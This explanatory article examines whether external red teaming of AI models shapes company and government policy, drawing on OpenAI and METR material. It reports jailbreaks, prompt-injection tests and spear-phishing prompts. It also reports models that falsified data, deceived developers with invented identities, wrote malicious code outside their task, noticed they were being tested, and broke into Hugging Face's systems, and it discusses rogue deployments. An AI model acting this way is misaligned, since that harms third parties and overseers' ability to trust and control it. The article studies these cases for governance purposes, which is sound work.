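# Can External Red Teaming Influence AI Safety Regulation and Policy?

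## What external red teaming is, and what would count as influence on policy

External red teaming is the adversarial testing of an AI system by people who do not work for the company that developed it. The testers act as a hostile or careless user might and look for harmful behaviour and weak points, such as a chatbot that helps to plan an attack or an image generator whose filter can be bypassed with a synonym. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since 2022. Governments have written the practice into policy documents, and OpenAI has told prospective testers that they could help shape policy.

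It is hard to establish whether testers' findings change a law, a regulation or an official decision. "Policy" can mean a company's rules or a state's, and "influence" can mean anything from an email someone read to a new statute.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth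 that taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook*, a Ministry of Defence guide, uses the term in the same broad sense, to mean testing any organisation's plans and ideas by structured argument.

Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent teams attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve that organisation's security. In both the military and computer-security traditions, the red team reports to the organisation it attacked, where a general or head of security can act on the findings. This matters for policy because neither tradition includes passing the findings on to a legislature,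 and when the system is secret, sharing them more widely would itself be a security problem.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early proposal to apply red teaming to AI, listed among its open questions whether any mechanisms existed to promote the uptake of lessons from red-team exercises. Use of the method then grew much faster than knowledge of how to promote that uptake. AI red teamers may still try to break into a system, but Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that they increasingly try to provoke a model into hateful, false or otherwise unwanted answers.

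Specialists disagree about what red teaming lost when it was adapted to AI. Majumdar and colleagues argue that it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and ignores the organisation around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming, and argues that AI teams should also test the ordinary software to which a model connects. On either view, a team that attacks only the model will produce findings only about the model, and a regulator will learn little from them about whether the company makes sound release decisions.

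### Neither a benchmark nor an audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone with access can run it on ten models and compare the scores. Red teamers instead choose each attempt based on the model's last answer. Their method is therefore useful where nobody yet knows what to measure, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper from the company itself. What a red team finds can then become the basis for a benchmark. For instance, red teamers working on GPT-4 discovered that the model could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, and OpenAI then built tests to measure that ability.

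External red teaming cannot measure how often a failure happens. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show what else is wrong. A clean result is even weaker evidence, since it may only mean that nobody looked. Feffer and colleagues describe testers under time pressure who kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. There is also some dispute about how well red teaming finds unexpected risks. Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of novel risks first among its benefits, but *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in a September 2023 workshop held for the UK government counted unknown risks among the things it identifies poorly.

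An audit checks whether a company's claims are true or whether the company meets a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify the most advanced developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit would examine how a company protects its models from theft and makes safety decisions, as well as how the models behave. It would end in a conclusion that regulators, insurers or customers could rely on.

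A red team exercise produces a list of things that went wrong, but no pass or fail result, because no one has set a pass mark. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the older literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. The UK workshop reached a related view, that red teaming is not a governance mechanism in itself. A separate process is needed to decide how to act on the findings.

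### Who the outside testers are

Commissioned testers work under an agreement with the developer, who arranges the test and sets its terms. Some are individual experts; others are third-party evaluators, outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that assess models or a developer's safety practices. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal models, data and staff. Independent testers have no agreement with the developer and usually have only the access available to the public. Government institutes are state bodies that test advanced models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists its own network of red teamers, third-party testing organisations and these two government institutes (under their earlier names) as separate partners.

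In a footnote to its 2023 call for testers, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used "red team" for a broad range of methods, and that clearer terms would help to avoid false assurances. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress tests of particular safeguards. It gives other names to outside evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which experts score how useful a model is in their field. Others still use the term broadly. The broad sense is more useful for a question about policy, because OpenAI's categories will not matter to a legislator who hears that outsiders got dangerous help from a chatbot.

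### What OpenAI offered in September 2023

On 19 September 2023, OpenAI invited specialists in fields from chemistry and law to child safety and linguistics to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool from which it would draw testers at various stages of a model's development (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). Applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI gave the "unique opportunity to shape the development of safer AI technologies and policies" as the reason to join. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI (2025) still described the network as active in an update on its voluntary commitments for that year's Paris summit.

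OpenAI would pay members of the network for the projects they took part in. It would choose who tested what, so no member could expect to test every new model, and some might work as little as five hours a year. A non-disclosure agreement covered work for the network, and OpenAI warned that involvement in its projects might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members could still publish their other research. OpenAI also said it had published many earlier findings in blog posts and in system cards, which developers release with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

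These terms are ordinary for a consultant with early access to an unreleased product, but odd for someone who hopes to influence legislation, because they may prevent the tester from telling a legislator anything. OpenAI called the network's work a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits", and so left the binding checks to others. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the point a year later, writing that red teaming needs externally specified thresholds and a way to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

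Much then depends on what "policies" means, which OpenAI did not define in the call. In the white paper, the company's staff use the word for OpenAI's own rules. After a round of testing, they write, the team asks whether an existing policy covers each troubling example and, if none does, whether to write a new one. The documents they mention are the company's usage policies and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. On that reading, OpenAI could keep its promise without telling any government what the testers found. A tester whose report leads to a new rule in the usage policies has shaped policy, and that rule may affect hundreds of millions of people, but OpenAI can delete it at any time and its competitors need not adopt it. Influence on public policy, meaning laws, regulations and the decisions of officials, is the harder test.

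### Five steps from a finding to a rule

Students of government have long had a similar problem with academic research, which everyone funds and few can prove that anyone used. Knott and Wildavsky answered it with a ladder whose rungs run from transmitting the research to applying it. Landry and colleagues, in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, examined where social scientists get stuck, and found the main barriers at the very bottom, between not passing the research on and passing it on. Those researchers were not, as a rule, bound by a developer's non-disclosure agreement. For red teaming, five steps will do:

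1. The finding reaches the people at the developer who take decisions about the model.
2. It reaches government or the public.
3. Somebody cites it in a policy debate or a policy text.
4. A changed rule or official decision follows.
5. Evidence shows that the finding made the difference.

An invented case shows how far a red-teaming finding can be from influencing public policy. A pharmacist tests an unreleased chatbot for its developer. When she asks in English how much of a painkiller to give a baby, the chatbot refers her to a doctor. When she asks in Portuguese, it gives her an adult dose. Her written report reaches step 1 only when the staff who decide on the release read it, not while it is still in a contractor's spreadsheet. Suppose they then delay the launch for a week and block dosage questions in every language. Some children may be safer as a result, and the company has changed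 what it calls its policy, but the finding is still at step 1 for public policy.

The finding reaches step 2 when the developer describes the fault in its system card or lets the pharmacist tell the medicines regulator. It reaches step 3 some months later, when the regulator cites the system card in a consultation paper on medical chatbots. It reaches step 4 when the final rule requires developers to test any chatbot that discusses medicines in every language they offer it in.

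Step 4 records only the order of events, so it doesn't show that the pharmacist's finding caused the change. A newspaper report of a poisoned infant that same spring might have prompted it. Or the regulator may have planned the language clause all along, and an official added the citation to make the consultation paper look better supported. Officials do use research to justify what they have already decided. Reaching step 5 would require evidence such as an earlier draft that covered only English and a memo in which officials give the pharmacist's finding as their reason for widening it. Outsiders seldom see such documents, so we should expect few cases at step 5 even if red teamers have a good deal of influence.

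A finding need not move through the steps of the scale in order. An independent tester may publish first, so that the developer learns of the fault when everyone else does. Confidentiality also makes the lower steps harder to assess, since a developer might describe a finding to a minister in private without outsiders knowing. Because the scale can rank only what people can document, it may miss the influence of a finding that left no public trace.

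### Using the findings and adopting the practice

About six weeks after OpenAI's call for experts, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentions red teaming eight times, by Feffer and colleagues' count. The order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and calls for federal guidelines on how to do it. Ahmad and colleagues write that the methods of companies such as OpenAI partly informed NIST's work on those guidelines. The government took a method from the companies, which is a fair amount of influence on public policy. This kind of influence is adoption of the practice, in which red teaming itself enters the rules regardless of what any red team found. Use of findings is a different kind, which requires a particular discovery to change a decision or a rule.

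A policy that calls for red teaming is not evidence that red-team findings influenced policy. The drafters of the October 2023 executive order could have written the same text even if every earlier red team had found nothing, because they could rely on decades of practice in computer security and on AI developers' own enthusiasm. The order's definition of red teaming doesn't depend on particular findings either. As Feffer and colleagues point out, it leaves open which risks red teaming should catch, who should take part and what should happen to the results. Professional support for red teaming is not evidence of influence for the same reason. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before they deploy powerful models, but someone could hold that view without having read any red-team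 reports.

Adopting red teaming may even make officials less likely to use its results. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teaming as a kind of reassurance that eases the fears of governments and investors about a new product. An official who is reassured because a test took place has less reason to ask what it found.

The same executive order could also have helped, because it required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the federal government, which would have routinely brought findings to step 2. The order has since been rescinded. Even while in force, such a requirement only gets results to officials. Showing that officials read them and decided differently because of them would take separate evidence.

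## From a red team's finding to a change in the product

A commissioned tester's findings go directly to the company that controls the model. OpenAI described how it runs this kind of testing in November 2024, in the white paper by Ahmad and colleagues and in a shorter post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). In each round of testing, which OpenAI calls a campaign, outsiders supply much of the material, but OpenAI makes nearly all the decisions.

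### How a campaign runs

Before any outside testers arrive, OpenAI's staff draw up a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm with the system and how, and use it to choose the areas to test. They consider early test results, the abilities they expect the new model to have gained, and problems with earlier models. Each area ideally comes with questions. In medicine, testers might ask whether the model has become more over-confident or invents more citations. Ahmad and colleagues explain that internal teams generally set these first priorities because they know the model and see the early results first.

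OpenAI then chooses people to fit the list. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more. Outsiders can refine or widen the list once they join, but if nobody at OpenAI thought of a subject, a specialist in it won't be there to suggest it.

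OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers get, and that choice affects what their findings can show. Testing an early version without safeguards can show the company which risks exist before safeguards are added, but early versions are harder to use, and further training may make the results obsolete. A later version with most of its safeguards in place is closer to what the public will get. Only the released product matches it exactly, and by then a finding comes too late to protect the first users. If the pharmacist in the earlier example got her adult dose from an early version, OpenAI could reasonably reply that the finished one refuses, and she would need access to the finished one to check.

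The company also chooses the interface and writes the instructions. Some testers get programming access to send prompts in bulk. Others use the ordinary product or a special platform that displays several answers side by side. Testers can explore freely in a chat window, while a data-labelling screen steers them into set tasks and produces tidier data. The instructions may describe the model, its safeguards and the risks OpenAI cares most about, or they may just tell testers to look for any problems they can find.

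Testers usually submit each finding in a set format, with the prompt and the model's answer, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and an explanation of how they chose the rating. OpenAI can use an example in this form as a test with little change. The format is less suited to a conclusion about the company, such as that it has no plan for controlling its next model. A regulator might care more about that kind of conclusion than about any single bad answer.

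After the campaign, OpenAI's staff sort the examples against the company's own rules. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and developers may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. They promise to consider the results carefully, but describe no way for a tester to contest the company's decision.

A finding that gets through the sorting can lead to changes to the model itself, safeguards around it such as lists of blocked keywords, or new policies. Lama Ahmad, who ran OpenAI's red teaming, gave these examples in a talk summarised in OpenAI Forum's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024). OpenAI decides which of these changes to make, if any, and whether to tell anyone. The white paper describes publishing the findings that influenced a decision as optional for developers.

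### What early findings changed

The clearest early example of external red teaming changing a product is DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022. Outside testers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the filters by using "visual synonyms", alternative terms for things the filters would block. In response, OpenAI strengthened the filters before deploying the system.

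OpenAI also turned testers' findings on DALL-E 3 into a test that it can run on later models without calling the testers back. The testers found gaps that let through misleading images, pictures of self-harm, and sexual content obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like theirs. In DALL-E 3, a language model writes the request that goes to the image generator, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check that this language model refused or adequately rewrote any prompt that broke the rules. Testers' discovery of GPT-4's skill with Base64, described in the previous section, led to tests in a similar way.

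People testing the speech mode of GPT-4o in 2024 noticed that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's voice. A fraudster could use that ability, but it was also a fault in the product, since the assistant was supposed to use only its preset voices. OpenAI built safeguards against it and a test that detects when the voice drifts. It also used the testers' recordings, which covered many voices and accents, to check how well the model performed for different speakers.

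These cases are good evidence that outside findings change products, but weak evidence of how often, because OpenAI selected them and gives no count of the findings it rejected. As Ahmad and colleagues describe them, none of the changes required the company to drop a feature or change a launch date. For its 2024 model o1, OpenAI lists what outsiders examined, including attack planning and laboratory science, but does not name a change that followed in either the white paper or the post.

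A product can also change after the testers have finished. By April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had launched plug-ins that let ChatGPT book and order things through other companies' services. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had been on the GPT-4 red team but was by then an outside critic. He told the Financial Times (2023) that plug-ins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

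### The GPT-4 tester who went to the board

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), Nathan Labenz describes what happened when his main finding was about OpenAI itself. He published the essay that November, days after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. He doesn't think he got Altman fired.

Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer, and he got early access to GPT-4 in August 2022. The model struck him so much that he asked to join the safety review. He then tested it for two months, by his own account for 80 hours a week and without pay. He thought only half of the roughly 30 people on the red team were engaged, and he says OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. The first version tried to do whatever he asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version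 that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch, because he expected GPT-4 to do far more good than harm. But he warned that the company did not have the model under control, and that without advances in safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before launch. As he tells it, staff thanked him for the feedback and said they could not discuss that.

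Friends in AI safety research suggested that Labenz take his concerns to OpenAI's board. The member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, another red teamer he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation, and staff dropped Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company. Labenz writes that when the board member looked into his concerns, staff told her he was not to be trusted. She thanked him and said she would handle the matter internally from then on.

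Labenz is the source for both sides of his exchange with OpenAI, and he doesn't name the board member. The details therefore depend on one participant's memory, a year after the event and during a public row. Aviv Ovadya, another GPT-4 tester and a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also had doubts about the process. In the month of the launch, he told Marketplace that this kind of testing needed to go further (*GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*).

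The essay also describes an ordinary finding that is in some ways more worrying. During the project Labenz wrote a prompt that made GPT-4 carry out spear phishing, a scam in which the attacker tailors messages to a particular victim. He says the same prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, refused it. A subtler prompt still worked on GPT-4 Turbo. If he is right, about a year passed between the red team's work and a partial fix. Labenz thought OpenAI could have solved the problem at modest cost but had not made it a priority, though he could imagine a decent argument for that choice.

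He considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. ChatGPT's launch soon afterwards reassured him, since OpenAI was trying out its controls on a weaker model first, and by the time he wrote the essay he gave the company a good deal of credit. He also welcomed the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other developers made to the White House in July 2023. By his description, they included independent audits of model behaviour, which he had argued for in his red-team report. This doesn't show that his report influenced public policy, because he offers no evidence that anyone in government saw it, and he was not the only person to propose auditing AI developers.

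### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now uses more outside organisations and publishes far more of their results. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for managing severe risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the following outside tests, several of which compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

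| Outside tester | Subject of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Instructions hidden in material that the model reads | An estimated 8.5% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts; 27.0% for Sol |
| SecureBio | Safeguards against dangerous biology requests | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests (Sol: 66.2%) and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones (Sol: 99%) |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges (Sol: 34); no success against fully hardened targets |
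| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task (Sol: 36 of 100) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Staying within the scope of a simulated cybersecurity task | Took malicious actions out of scope in 60 of 499 runs; 2 of 500 under more explicit limits |
| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

OpenAI published these results even though some are unflattering. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to its task. It also invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. Every target was simulated, and the institute could not tell to what extent the model acted this way because it suspected the targets weren't real.

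OpenAI also publishes Apollo's warning that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo had access to a near-final version for three days, and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. Such short, late access also leaves little time to change anything, a problem discussed in a later section.

It is much harder to find out what OpenAI did with the results. The company does not credit any of these tests with a specific change to Astra when it describes them. It does say that it added safeguards after automated searches by its internal red team found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary for the launch, refers to a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" without separating the two. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier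 rounds of testing on each new model. Some of those probably came from outsiders, but readers can't tell which.

The result from the four private firms depends heavily on how OpenAI judged jailbreaks. The firms had better access than ordinary users, including feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. OpenAI first assessed how much behaviour forbidden under its policies a jailbreak unlocked. It then measured whether the jailbreak made the model worse at the task, since an attack that impairs the model is of little use to a criminal. For cybersecurity it used ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is a sensible way to rank severity, but OpenAI wrote the policies and chose the measure. A result of "none" could reflect strong safeguards or a high threshold, and OpenAI doesn't describe what the firms found below that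 threshold.

Irregular's findings have a clearer path to a fix, though the products to be fixed belong to other companies. Its tests with Astra uncovered previously unknown security flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which Irregular is disclosing through the usual reporting process.

Outside experts also influenced OpenAI's internal policy for future models, though through consultation rather than by attacking a model. The company invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on models that might give experts serious help developing new biological weapons. OpenAI says they helped it define the threats, choose what to measure, and add to the safeguards it is considering.

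OpenAI links specific changes to an accident far more readily than to any test it commissioned. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed strict controls on training and evaluation, and built a new test of whether a model will attack infrastructure outside its assigned task. It is perhaps harder for a company to put off responding to an accident with an outside victim than to a finding in a tester's report.

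### Whether an outside finding has held up a release

None of these cases provides evidence that an outside finding delayed or stopped a launch. OpenAI strengthened DALL-E 2's filters before deployment, but Ahmad and colleagues do not say that the work moved the date. GPT-4 came out several months after Labenz's warnings, but OpenAI had told the red team from the start that the launch would not be immediate. Outsiders may have caused delays that nobody reported, since a company can quietly move a date it never announced.

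The company makes the formal decision. For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which contains details OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication. An internal Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The outside testers' results may have informed that judgement, but OpenAI describes no result from them that would have required it to delay the launch.

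Later the same month, OpenAI did stop a release because of its own tests. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

The UK institute had found a broadly similar failure in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. But the institute had designed its simulation to be difficult, and OpenAI's own evaluations suggested that GPT-6 Astra respected limits better than the model it replaced. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse, so it would be unfair to conclude from these two cases that OpenAI acts only on its own findings. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 does show that safety tests can stop a release, which makes it more noticeable that no outside tester's findings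 are known to have done so.

This evidence reaches step 2 of the five-step scale. Findings about DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o reached people who could change the products, and OpenAI made those findings public, as it did with the outside results on Astra. Labenz made his own findings public a year late, after he had lost his place on the red team. Step 3 would require a regulator or legislator to cite one of these findings, and this material contains no example of that.

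## What confidentiality and redaction allow outsiders to say

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that red teaming results are rarely made public because the work involves controversial material and most organisations doing it have strong reasons not to share their findings. They expected the problem to get worse as more capable models produced more alarming results. They wanted companies to have better incentives to share findings when it was safe, and released almost 39,000 of their own testers' attacks for others to study.

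A developer can limit what outsiders report in several ways. Under a non-disclosure agreement like the one for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, the pharmacist who got a wrong dose in Portuguese may be unable to tell anyone outside the company. If the developer instead has a contractual right to redact non-public information from her report, she can publish, but the developer might cut the drug's name and the language. Or the developer can give her access only to the English version, so she never sees the error.

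METR, the non-profit evaluator, provides the fullest public record of how such terms work, because it usually states what a developer let it see and whether the developer removed anything. Most of the METR reports discussed here check a company's argument about risk, so they are closer to audits than to red teaming, but the company controls what becomes public in much the same way.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

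Anthropic's risk reports set out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an early report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and supplied more non-public evidence when METR followed up. With access to both drafts, METR judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

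METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its ability to catch Opus 4 reasoning towards bad ends. The model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's tests would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely and lowered its confidence only slightly. Both documents went through several revisions during the exchange, so METR had some effect on the published versions.

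In March 2026, METR (2026) again reviewed an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the 11 February version and then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and said it expected the public version to change to match the revision.

The review of 8 May 2026 was much less favourable. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before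 fully automating it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR thus published a plain criticism of Anthropic's reasoning even though it depended on Anthropic for access.

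The May review also shows how a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and the full survey results, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Counting redactions will therefore understate how much evidence readers can't see.

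Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, so it does sometimes publish unflattering facts unprompted. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

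METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November, after reading the public report, a private version and other non-public data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have established that from the public version alone. But METR said that Anthropic's redactions limited how well it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

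Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a more specific conclusion in her own name. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Based on the policy and her colleagues' work, she thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is her interpretation, and Anthropic had not yet said whether it thought it had crossed the threshold. A regulator would still want to hear about such a finding, because Anthropic set the threshold itself.

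### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On the same day, METR published a separate, larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's staff carried it out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

Anthropic gave METR access that METR called unprecedented to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, measures of how efficient its training methods had become, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic and METR had agreed in advance on the scope of the interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share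 even with METR.

METR's main estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement by METR's researchers, some of whom disagreed with each other.

A narrower statistical estimate supports it. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

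METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered that figure very uncertain. People at Anthropic told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers and rarely contributed entirely on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. The employees put little effort into their answers, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

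METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

Inside access changed the result. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders could not settle that argument without data that only Anthropic had.

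### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts included the detailed description of the data METR had seen and the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

METR published an explanation of the redactions, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces it in German. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept out.

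Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

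His safety argument is serious. Suppose that a change in how Anthropic filters its training data had produced a third of the acceleration. An outside statistician would need to know about that change to check METR's estimate, but a competitor who learned of it could copy it the same day. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, and had ordinary business reasons to protect the same facts, so readers can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone.

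METR acknowledged that the cuts kept the public from weighing the missing evidence for itself or comparing it with evidence from elsewhere. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal for a question this important.

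Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unredacted report makes a stronger case. He may be right, since METR's staff saw the full report before reaching their conclusions. But the missing pages may also be messier than the published ones, as METR's remark about several interpretations suggests. Readers who suspect that the benchmark index exaggerates the speedup can't check this against the removed data. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepts them if the report couldn't have been released otherwise. He also wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full version. A later section describes how legislators responded.

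The published conclusion still helps officials considerably, because most of what they know about the technology's risks comes from the companies. It gives them a reason to ask questions and shows them which documents exist. But it would be a weak basis for a rule that Anthropic or a rival wanted to contest, because the regulator could not produce the underlying evidence to defend the rule.

### The four-company report and its silent exit

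METR had accepted quite different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR examined whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them very hard to detect or shut down.

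The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR described this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval. METR first wrote a private report for each participant, agreed with that company which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the joint report. Participants saw the public draft a week before its planned publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

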